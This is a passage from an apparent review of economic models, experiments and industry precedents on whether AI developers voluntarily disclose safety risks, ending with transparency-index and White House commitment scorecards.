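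The case for confidentiality is also weaker when rewards are small. With the outside reward that produces a return of 4, public warnings provoke so much pursuit that a confidential channel replacing them entirely would do as well even if it delivered only about a seventh as much protection. With no outside reward, pursuit is rare, and the channel would have to deliver nearly three quarters as much protection to do as well.

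These figures count only accidents, so they leave out the value of the public knowing about the hazard, which was much of what the signatories of the open letter wanted. They also assume that whoever receives a confidential report acts on it and never leaks it.

### Hidden capabilities and mutual restraint

In Ding's model, secrecy about progress keeps the rival calm, but over a longer period it may alarm the rival instead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continually choose how fast to develop their technology, while safety research advances at a steady, slower speed. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or advance only as fast as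 safety does.

The firms can't sustain pacing if the danger is low, but they can if it is high enough. In between, pacing and racing are both self-sustaining. Pacing lasts in this middle range because a firm that starts racing can expect the other to follow soon, which deters it only if the other firm would notice.

Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, after a fixed delay. During the delay, a firm can build a lead that its rival will never close. For example, suppose a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's capability lowers it at a rate of 1, the discount rate is 3, safety advances at half the maximum speed, and disaster arrives at a rate of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety. Under their formula, pacing is then worth 0.400 to each firm per unit of initial profit. Breaking away is worth 0.345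 if the rival notices immediately, but 0.417 if it never does. The two choices are equally good when the delay is about 0.61, where 1 is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability, and pacing collapses if the delay is any longer.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by admitting an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This gives firms a self-interested reason to be open about internal deployment, which customers don't ask about. But it is a reason for mutual rather than unilateral openness, because a firm that discloses alone shows that it isn't cheating but doesn't learn whether its rival is. And where the firms' own losses from disaster are too small to make pacing attractive, transparency won't produce it.

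The two models conflict less than they seem to. In both, a firm speeds up when it learns that its rival has pulled ahead. In Ding's model, the firm that is behind learns this once the lead already exists, so it rushes. In the pacing model, a firm expects its rival to find out about any lead, so it never tries to build one. Openness about progress therefore looks most useful when developers adopt it before any of them is far ahead.

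Partial openness can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop developing but can't restart. When each firm learns slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster, even if they would have stopped with instant detection. But if each firm also has moderate doubts about whether its rival would ever stop, a small improvement in transparency can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, because with faster detection each firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops first. A larger improvement restores the equilibrium.

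*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an older and better-known model with a more pessimistic result. It found that the more teams know about their own and one another's capabilities, the greater the danger. But each team in the model chooses only once how much safety to give up for speed, so no team can slow down in response to another team slowing down.

All of these models concern information about capabilities. Under them, developers have much less reason to hide how their safeguards work or how often those safeguards fail, unless a rival could also infer progress from those details.

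### Why a provider may invest too little in safety

Companies' silence about their safeguards would matter less if they had good reason to make them strong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much customers give them such a reason. In its economic model, one provider supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost. Each agency can pay for extra safety training, or the provider can do the training once for all of them.

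The provider suffers no direct loss from accidents. It gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model, and bargaining over the fee leaves the agencies with part of that benefit. The provider therefore invests as if safety were worth less than it is. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, the usefulness of its safety data grows with the square root of the amount, and the agencies still do some training themselves. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more than is best for their joint profit because they compete for travellers.

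Shifting some of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. In Tsoy's extension of the model, adding competing providers lowers fees but also leaves investment unchanged.

In Tsoy's model, the agencies know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a price, yet the provider can still underinvest. Full disclosure to customers would therefore not be enough to produce the right amount of safety, although the model does not address disclosure directly. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers have even less reason to pay for protection against.

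### How much depends on the assumptions

Ding, Fudenberg and Koh all limit the contest to two firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows more. It models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so only the comparison between competing and following the common rule is informative. Each added competitor makes the others hurry more. Two laboratories put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50 percent, and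 four put in 95 percent, the most the model allows.

Economists disagree about whether adding competitors has this effect. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that having at least two competitors creates the danger and that additional ones make everyone less reckless. Even Gan's result weakens if each new laboratory brings its own hazard. Individual laboratories may then slow down, although total risk still rises in the calibrated cases. In Ding's model, extra rivals could increase the disadvantage of giving a warning by adding pursuers, or reduce it if each pursuer expected a smaller share of the prize.

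Gan identifies a form of disclosure that would end the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard added by its own research. A laboratory that delays publication gets a head start for as long as it waits, and keeping research private restores the incentive to race. Voluntary disclosure by a single company falls far short of immediate publication by all of them.

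Ding also assumes that warnings are truthful and reveal nothing directly about progress. Real announcements often include benchmark results, as Anthropic's did, so a rival has less need to infer progress from the warning. If laboratories could exaggerate hazards, defenders would respond less to each warning, and an honest laboratory would gain less by giving one. The model starts after the evaluation is over, so it leaves out any temptation to skip the evaluation.

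The reassuring result about unrewarded warnings assumes that an accident would harm both laboratories. Ding notes that it can fail if a warning protects the laboratory's own users while the rival's haste endangers outsiders whose losses the laboratory ignores. The public would then benefit from a warning more than the laboratory's willingness to give one suggests.

Finally, B must believe that it can still catch up. If it could not, news of A's progress would discourage B, which would give advanced laboratories a reason to publicise their findings. There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move paid more immediately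 but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end.

Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Unsafe play was no less common when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and participants' attitudes to risk did not predict it. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind played unsafe more than those who were ahead. The first pattern was robust, but the second was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Nobody in the experiment issued a warning, so the experiment supports Ding's assumption about rivals only indirectly.

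### Predictions that data could test

Researchers can't tell from published warnings whether leading laboratories withhold more than others, because they can't see what each laboratory withheld. Ding suggests requiring laboratories to keep confidential logs of their evaluations with an oversight body or outside evaluator. A researcher could then compare the share of positive findings that leading laboratories publish with the share that others do.

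A law requiring laboratories to publish their findings would allow another test of the model. Rivals should react more strongly to a finding that a laboratory was forced to publish than to the same finding published voluntarily, because a compelled report is more likely to come from an advanced laboratory. In the example, rivals react to every compelled report and to 60.61 percent of voluntary ones. But the law might also change which tests laboratories run, which would make the comparison less reliable.

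A rival's reaction is hard to measure. A model released soon after a competitor's warning may have been planned for months, so researchers would need training and release schedules from before the warning. They would also have to separate faster capability research from defensive steps, such as giving security teams earlier access to a model. Ding cites one case of a company responding quickly to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it started a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Because the rumours included no safety warning, the case doesn't show whether proof of a hazard would have made OpenAI hesitate.

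The pacing model predicts that developers will find it easier to slow down together once outsiders can see their internal progress. With so few developers, it would be hard to tell whether openness led to restraint or companies already inclined to restraint chose to be open. Tsoy's model predicts that a provider will invest more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges by use, and more when it has many business customers. Testing this would require figures on safety spending, which the companies would have to supply.

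## Laboratory experiments and the record of other industries

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can see what silent participants are withholding, which they can't do with AI companies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used this advantage in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* to test the unraveling prediction, that suspicion of silence pushes nearly everyone to disclose. Participants reported good news and withheld bad news, and many of the people they were reporting to weren't suspicious enough of silence.

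### How people interpret silence

Jin and colleagues recruited 324 people, most of them undergraduates, and paired them anonymously at computers for 45 rounds. In each round the computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to one member of the pair, the sender. The sender could report the number or say nothing, but could not lie. The other member, the receiver, then guessed the number in steps of one half. The receiver earned 110 units of experimental money for a correct guess, 90 for a guess that was off by one, and less for a worse one. The sender earned 110 if the receiver guessed 5, 90 if the receiver guessed 4, and less for lower guesses, whatever the real number was.

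This design removed most of the reasons economists have given for why unraveling might fail. Reporting was free, every sender knew the number, and every receiver knew that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report. In theory, everyone holding a 2 or more should report, and receivers should assume that a blank message means a 1.

Some participants received no feedback after each round. Others saw the true number, whether the sender had reported it, the guess and their own payoff. Some kept the same role throughout, while the computer randomly assigned roles to others every round.

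| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders reporting a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders reporting a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders reporting a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders reporting a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders reporting a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
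| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Without feedback, more than half of the senders with a 2 hid it. This was the profitable choice, because receivers guessed about 2.25 on average when senders stayed silent. Senders understood this, and when Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards what receivers had guessed, their answers were close to the true average.

In the groups without feedback, receivers thought senders had reported about 27 percent of the 2s, but the true figure was about 42 percent. They underestimated the reporting of 3s as well. They therefore believed the numbers behind blank messages were better than they were.

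This mistake was hard to correct. Receivers who had been senders in other rounds guessed no lower than those who never had. When the payoffs were multiplied by ten for one further decision, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues also showed some participants how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, which was enough to work out the average withheld number. The receivers' guesses did not fall over five more rounds.

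Feedback after every round made receivers' guesses more accurate, but slowly. In the first 15 rounds, receivers who saw the true number each time overestimated hidden numbers by about 0.3. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50 on average, and the true average was 1.46. Participants in fixed roles without feedback were still guessing 2.18 on average by then, when the true average was 1.59.

Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work best when buyers quickly discover a product's quality for themselves, as with the crunchiness of cereal, and less well when they don't, as with the fat in a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a kitchen. AI models have both kinds of qualities. A programmer who uses a model every day soon learns whether its code runs, so its developer gains little by hiding poor results on coding tests. But the programmer never learns whether the model's filters would have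 stopped somebody from building a weapon, and nobody later tells readers of a system card what a missing test would have shown.

The failure of the statistics gives some reason to doubt that published comparisons of AI companies' openness will make readers more suspicious. The evidence isn't decisive, because participants had only five rounds to use the figures, which described senders as a group. A comparison is easier to act on if it names the company that left something out.

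Film audiences also seem to judge non-disclosure too favorably. Jin and colleagues cite research by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo on films that studios withhold from critics until opening day. These films tend to be worse, but audiences don't fully account for that. A developer that launches a model before publishing its system card is doing something similar, although its users may take longer than a filmgoer to discover any problems.

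It's less clear how far these results apply to professional buyers. The participants were mostly students who took home about $27 each, and a bank's purchasing department has more expertise and more at stake. Jin and colleagues also estimated how naive each receiver was, and found that most were either almost fully naive or almost fully sceptical. Disclosure could therefore be much more complete than the average suggests in a market where sceptics do most of the buying. A 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, in which buyers bid against one another at auction, did produce unraveling. But people may have to learn scepticism again for each new subject. Li and Schipper found in 2018 that participants who had learned to play with one range of numbers had trouble applying the lesson to another. That is discouraging for AI, because its risks change with every generation of models.

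### Truthful reports that are hard to read

A sender can also report the truth in a way that leaves the receiver uninformed. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complex to make the report. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time and profited because receivers made systematic mistakes in interpreting them. One possible cause is that receivers didn't consider why a sender would complicate a simple fact.

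A duty to publish would not solve this problem. Some system cards run to hundreds of pages, and a company could disclose an alarming result in the middle of one. A busy customer might come away with the same impression as if the card had left it out.

The experiment doesn't show that long cards are evasive, however. Its senders had very little to convey, so the complexity served no purpose for the receiver, whereas a system card has to describe many tests and how testers ran each one. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) observes that company managers use complex disclosures sometimes to obscure and sometimes to inform, and finds that complexity doesn't rise or fall steadily with a firm's performance. The length of a system card is therefore poor evidence of its developer's motives. A better test is whether the developer states the worst result as plainly as the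 best one in the opening summary.

Long cards would matter less if a few experts read them and everyone else followed the experts' lead. *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity* (Qu, Williams and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on investors' incentives, suggests one way this can fail. Players in the experiment gained by matching what others did, much as a trader gains by anticipating what other traders will pay. Those who could understand an extra disclosure were less likely to analyse it when matching others mattered, especially if they believed the others wouldn't understand it. A shareholder in an AI company might similarly ignore a worrying passage on page 180 because it won't move the share price until other shareholders have read it. A hospital choosing software doesn't have this reason to ignore the passage, since its choice will affect it whatever other hospitals do.

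None of these experiments involved AI, and there appear to be no experiments from 2025 or 2026 on whether customers or investors act on AI safety information. A fairly simple direct test would be to show purchasing managers two system cards, identical except that one omits a biological test, and see whether the omission changes what they would pay. Until someone does this, the claim that business customers penalize companies for not disclosing AI risks rests on theory and on comparisons with other products.

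### Food labels and restaurant grades

Real industries have the large sums of money and experienced buyers that laboratory experiments lack. But they differ from AI, and from one another, in who gets hurt, how easily outsiders can measure the danger, how many firms there are, and what buyers learn from repeat purchases.

| Industry | Who bears the harm | Whether outsiders can measure it | Firms | What repeat buyers learn |
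|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad dressing | The buyer | Yes, from any bottle | Many | Taste, but not fat content |
| Restaurants | The diner | Yes, by inspecting the kitchen | Thousands | Little, unless they fall ill |
| Chemicals | Mainly neighbours and workers | Partly, from emissions | About 1,500 in the US | Nothing about pollution |
| Nuclear power | Mainly neighbours and workers | Yes, with access to the plant | Few | Nothing about accident risk |
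| Frontier AI | Users for errors, often strangers for misuse | Partly, and less for models used only internally | Few | Much about reliability, little about rare disasters |

Voluntary disclosure was incomplete even for salad dressing, which should be an easy case. American food companies could choose whether to print nutrition labels until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act (NLEA) made them compulsory on 8 May 1994 (FDA, *Important NLEA Dates*). *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used label information and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. It found that every low-fat dressing had a label under the voluntary system, but most of the fattier dressings did not.

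The better dressings thus disclosed their fat content, as the theory predicts, but disclosure did not spread to the rest. Fat content still varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and shoppers could not tell a moderately fatty one from the worst. Mathios found that when the law required labels on all dressings, sales of the fattest fell significantly.

Disclosure costs can stop unraveling partway even when shoppers interpret silence correctly. But printing a label is cheap, so cost alone doesn't easily explain why the makers of moderately fatty dressings didn't set themselves apart by labeling their fat content. Whatever the reason, the law gave shoppers information they couldn't infer from silence.

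In AI, the nearest equivalent of a low-fat label is a good result on a test that customers care about. Developers can be expected to publish such results, just as many universities, according to Jin and colleagues, publicised only the rankings in which they did well. The equivalent of the fattest dressing is a model with weak safeguards against misuse. Voluntary disclosure looks less likely for such a model than for the dressing, because the harm would fall mostly on strangers rather than on the buyer. Fat content is also easier to check, since anyone can buy a bottle and measure it. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't tell how hard someone more skilled would find it to get past the filters, and they can't test a model that never leaves the company.

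Restaurants show what happens when a business's decision not to disclose is easy to notice. In October 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona began offering restaurants a hygiene grade from A to D. Before starting an unannounced inspection, the inspector asked the manager whether the restaurant wanted its grade posted on the county's website. If the manager declined, the website displayed "not participating". The site listed the violations either way, so a determined diner could work out the grade.

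Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58 percent of the inspections after the change led to a posted grade. Restaurants agreed to disclosure in 66 percent of the inspections that earned an A, 49 percent of those that earned a B and 30 percent of those that earned a C or D. Declining disclosure was therefore only a weak sign of a lower grade. Of the restaurants that declined, 49 percent would have received an A, so a diner who assumed the worst about them would usually have been wrong.

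Among restaurants with an A, those with the fewest violations were 7 percentage points less likely to disclose their grades than the others. Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is countersignaling, in which a firm with other evidence of its quality stays silent to distinguish itself from mediocre firms that are eager to show their grades. A-grade restaurants with better Yelp reviews were also less likely to disclose, which supports this explanation. Simpler causes probably contributed, such as a manager being out when the inspector came.

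A prestigious AI developer might likewise feel that it has less to prove, but countersignaling would work only if the public had other evidence of its safety. For severe risks, there is no public evidence comparable to thousands of restaurant reviews, so readers have little reason to take a famous company's omission of a test as a sign of confidence.

Maricopa's managers also had to choose whether to disclose their grade before they knew it. They could often predict it, since a restaurant that had earned an A at one inspection had a 73 percent chance of an A at the next, but they couldn't hide a bad grade after seeing it. An AI company that decides what to publish after seeing its test results can disclose more selectively. It could give up this freedom by promising in advance to publish whatever a test found, but the Maricopa figures suggest that many companies would decline, including a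 good number with nothing to hide.

Los Angeles County offers more encouraging evidence for voluntary disclosure. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens, and within a month the county had passed a grading ordinance. After 16 January 1998, inspectors gave every restaurant they visited a card showing its grade. Each city in the county decided whether to make restaurants display the card, so for some months display was compulsory in some places and voluntary in others.

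In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 of these restaurants. Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent after the cards appeared. Before then, a restaurant's revenue had not responded to its hygiene score, but with the cards an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. Hygiene improved slightly less where display was voluntary than where it was compulsory, a small but statistically significant difference.

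Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become compulsory soon, so their behaviour may reflect the approaching law more than market pressure. By the end of 1998, 80 percent of the restaurants in the sample were in cities that had made display compulsory. Bederson and colleagues say that disclosure in many industries is typically incomplete until a government requires it or threatens to.

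This caveat applies fairly strongly to AI, because developers made some of their voluntary disclosures while legislators were debating whether to require them. A company that expects a law may publish early to gain practice or to influence the rules. Its disclosures are then weaker evidence of what it would do if the threat of legislation disappeared.

The Los Angeles cards also had two advantages over system cards. A government inspector decided the grade, and every restaurant received it in the same format, so diners could compare restaurants. AI developers run many of their own tests and choose how to describe them.

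Jin and Leslie also reported a third result, that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, but later analysis did not support it. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. They found that a severe salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards existed, and that illness was already falling as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

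Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still reason to think the cards changed how restaurants scored and where people ate, but there is no longer good evidence that they made diners healthier. Officials and commentators had cited the illness result in 61 percent of the debates over restaurant grading that Ho and colleagues identified. Better scores are therefore not proof of less harm. If AI companies' published safety scores improve, researchers will still need separate evidence that accidents and misuse have become rarer, and they will have far fewer cases to count than hospitals do.

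### The chemical industry's code of conduct

In the chemical industry, as with severe AI risks, the people in most danger are often not the customers. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in the 1980s, the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, launched a programme called Responsible Care.

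*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. Every member of the industry's association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to have a programme for reducing pollution but did not specify by how much, so each company set its own targets. Once a year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied mainly on embarrassment, for instance in front of other chief executives, and had never expelled a member for falling short.

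To find out whether the programme reduced pollution, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared the total with what they would expect from the plant's size and type of product.

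Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in their sectors, and to operate in dirtier sectors. After the programme began, they also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for fixed differences between companies, so King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that membership did any damage, though more confident that it didn't help. They acknowledge that their models explain little of the variation in performance, and that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

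The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A member could have cited this decline as proof that the programme worked, and only the comparison with non-members undermines that claim. King and Lenox could make the comparison because the law required plants to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. They note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no comparable public record of how often each company's safeguards fail.

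Like the Responsible Care codes, safety frameworks mostly describe procedures, let each company set its own thresholds, and usually leave the company to judge whether it has kept its promises. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies had more to gain from joining Responsible Care because the programme acted as a "smoke screen" that made them look like the cleaner members and helped them argue after an accident that they had followed accepted practice. An AI developer with poor safeguards could get the same benefit from a framework that reads much like everyone else's.

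The comparison has limits. With only a few frontier developers, journalists and researchers can examine each one more closely than they could 160 chemical firms. But people can measure chemical emissions in pounds, and nobody has an equally good unit for the danger of a model. The chemical case is also mainly about conduct. It shows that companies can adopt a common code and file reports without doing better than their competitors, but it doesn't measure how truthful the reports were.

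King and Lenox think the chemical industry's programme may have failed because it was protecting a shared reputation. A trade association can defend a reputation by changing what people think as well as by reducing pollution, whereas fishermen who agree to limit their catch suffer directly if the fish run out. AI companies share a reputation in much the same way. They also share some of the physical danger, because a large enough catastrophe would hurt their own staff and owners. This gives them a somewhat better reason to act than the chemical companies had.

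The association also aimed to protect its members from government intervention, and the history of car safety suggests why an industry might fear that openness would lead to regulation. Dranove and Jin report that a US requirement in 2000 to disclose how likely cars were to roll over helped bring about minimum rollover standards in 2005. This is an example of disclosure leading to oversight, a step that *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* leaves unstated.

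### Industry oversight that worked

American nuclear power companies had a more successful programme. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations assessed members' plants and dealt with most problems within the industry. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

Rees gave three reasons why the institute did better than Responsible Care. It involved fewer companies. Government regulation had reduced competition between them, so an operator was less likely to lose business by spending money on safety. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, stood behind the institute as what he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which could then inspect the plant for itself, and in one case the regulator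 ordered a shutdown.

The institute could discuss a plant's weaknesses without telling the public or the plant's critics, but every operator knew that ignoring its findings risked losing the right to run the reactor. Responsible Care also kept its members' reports private, but a company that did nothing faced no such consequence. King and Lenox infer that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who know enough to judge a company. Their candidates include regulators, independent certifiers, and journalists and campaign groups that publish firms' results.

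Like the nuclear industry, AI has few companies, but they compete more with each other. A nuclear operator could admit a fault to its peers with little fear of losing customers to them, which an AI developer can't do. A confidential channel for AI would therefore probably have to run through a body that does not compete with its members. That body would also need access to the models and some power to act on what it found. Nuclear power is a single case in which several favourable conditions were present at once, so we can't tell from it which of them AI could do without.

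An older example depended less on a regulator. According to Dranove and Jin, the National Board of Fire Underwriters set up a bureau in 1894, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical devices and report on their safety. Manufacturers paid a fee, and those with good products could distinguish themselves from inferior competitors. The fire insurers who sponsored the bureau had to pay when a building burned down, so they had a direct interest in accurate results even if buyers did not ask for them.

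Insurers could play a similar part in AI for harms that are common enough to price, such as data leaks or faulty advice. They could refuse cover, or charge more for it, when a developer had not submitted its model to an agreed test. Not disclosing would then cost the developer money even if its customers never noticed. This would work less well for the risks that most worried the letter's signatories. Insurers learned about electrical fires from many small losses, whereas an AI catastrophe might have no precedent and cost more than any insurer could pay.

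## Studies that score what AI companies disclose

There is no public record of how often safeguards fail, so researchers who compare AI companies mostly score what the companies publish. They have found that some companies publish several times as much as others. The claim that commercial incentives lead companies to withhold information doesn't obviously explain this difference if every developer faces much the same competition.

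### A falling average

The longest-running comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products are built.) The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether a company has published particular pieces of information about its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, using 34 indicators on the resources that went into the model, 30 on the model itself (including its risks and safeguards), and 36 on its distribution and use.

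Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit a report covering every indicator, and seven did. Wan's team compiled reports on six more companies from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89 percent of the time and resolved disagreements by discussion. Each company could then contest its score or supply more information.

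Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 in a year, and the French developer Mistral fell from 55 to 18.

The title accurately describes some companies, but the 17-point fall in the average exaggerates the change. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only 5 or 6 points. Seven of them lost points, while IBM gained 31 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16.

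Even this smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the indicators changed. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged, adapted 36 from older ones, and added 55 new ones. Many became harder to satisfy. For example, a company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained the model to have. Some indicators became easier to satisfy, because a company now had to name only its five largest sources of each type of data, and if a supplier held a figure the company lacked, the company could earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. Wan and colleagues don't estimate the net effect of these changes, so it's unclear how much of the 5- or 6-point fall reflects companies publishing less.

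The rise in 2024 has a similar weakness. In 2023 the researchers gathered the evidence themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. The public learned more largely because the researchers asked. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. One that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

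Mistral was among the companies that stopped submitting reports, which probably explains part of the fall in its score. It had also switched its main model from one that anyone could download to one it kept on its own servers. Meta submitted a report in both years, so a change in who compiled the evidence can't explain its result.

The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped publishing specific facts they used to disclose. OpenAI stopped naming the company whose computers it used for training. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. OpenAI also published much less about how it enforces its usage rules, which is the only one of these four changes that concerns safety.

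### Risks and safeguards, data and computing power

A company's total score is a poor measure of whether it discloses danger, because most of the indicators concern other subjects. On average, companies earned 32 percent of the points for risks and 37 percent for safeguards built into the model. They earned 26 percent for computing power and 15 percent for the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. The table converts Wan and colleagues' percentages for each company into points.

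| Company | Total (out of 100) | Risks and safeguards (out of 10) | Computing power and data properties (out of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | 14 |
| Writer | 72 | 4 | 11 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 3 | 1 |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | 0 |
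| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI's total of 35 is below average, but it ties with Anthropic for second place on risks and safeguards. Neither company earned any points for disclosures about computing power or the properties of its data. Those subjects matter for copyright, competition and the environment, but they were not the main worry of the signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI's low total is therefore not proof that it hides how dangerous its models are. Writer's total is twice OpenAI's, but it earned fewer points for risks and safeguards.

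A high score for risk disclosure doesn't necessarily mean a company has disclosed much about catastrophic risks, either. IBM earned all five points for risks. The results it supplied included seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on a test covering topics such as explicit content, discrimination and leaks of personal information. A business customer might find these scores useful, but a reader would learn little from them about biological weapons or loss of control.

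Companies were also much more willing to publish their models' capabilities than their risks. Twelve of the thirteen published results from capability tests. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Economic theory predicts this pattern. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, whereas reporting risks may expose a company to lawsuits.

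### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not journalism or leaks. Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed only 76 percent of the time, partly because the commitments were vague (one was to "protect children"), and the whole team settled the disagreements.

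The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, Anthropic second with 80 percent, and Apple last with 13.3 percent. The average somewhat overstates the companies' performance, because those that made no audio or images automatically received the points for labelling AI-generated audio and images.

A company could have scored low without breaking its commitments. Only one of the eight, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven privately and scored zero on them. The results for public reporting are therefore the most relevant to voluntary disclosure. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. The commitment asked for both, though it let companies leave out results that would be irresponsible to publish.

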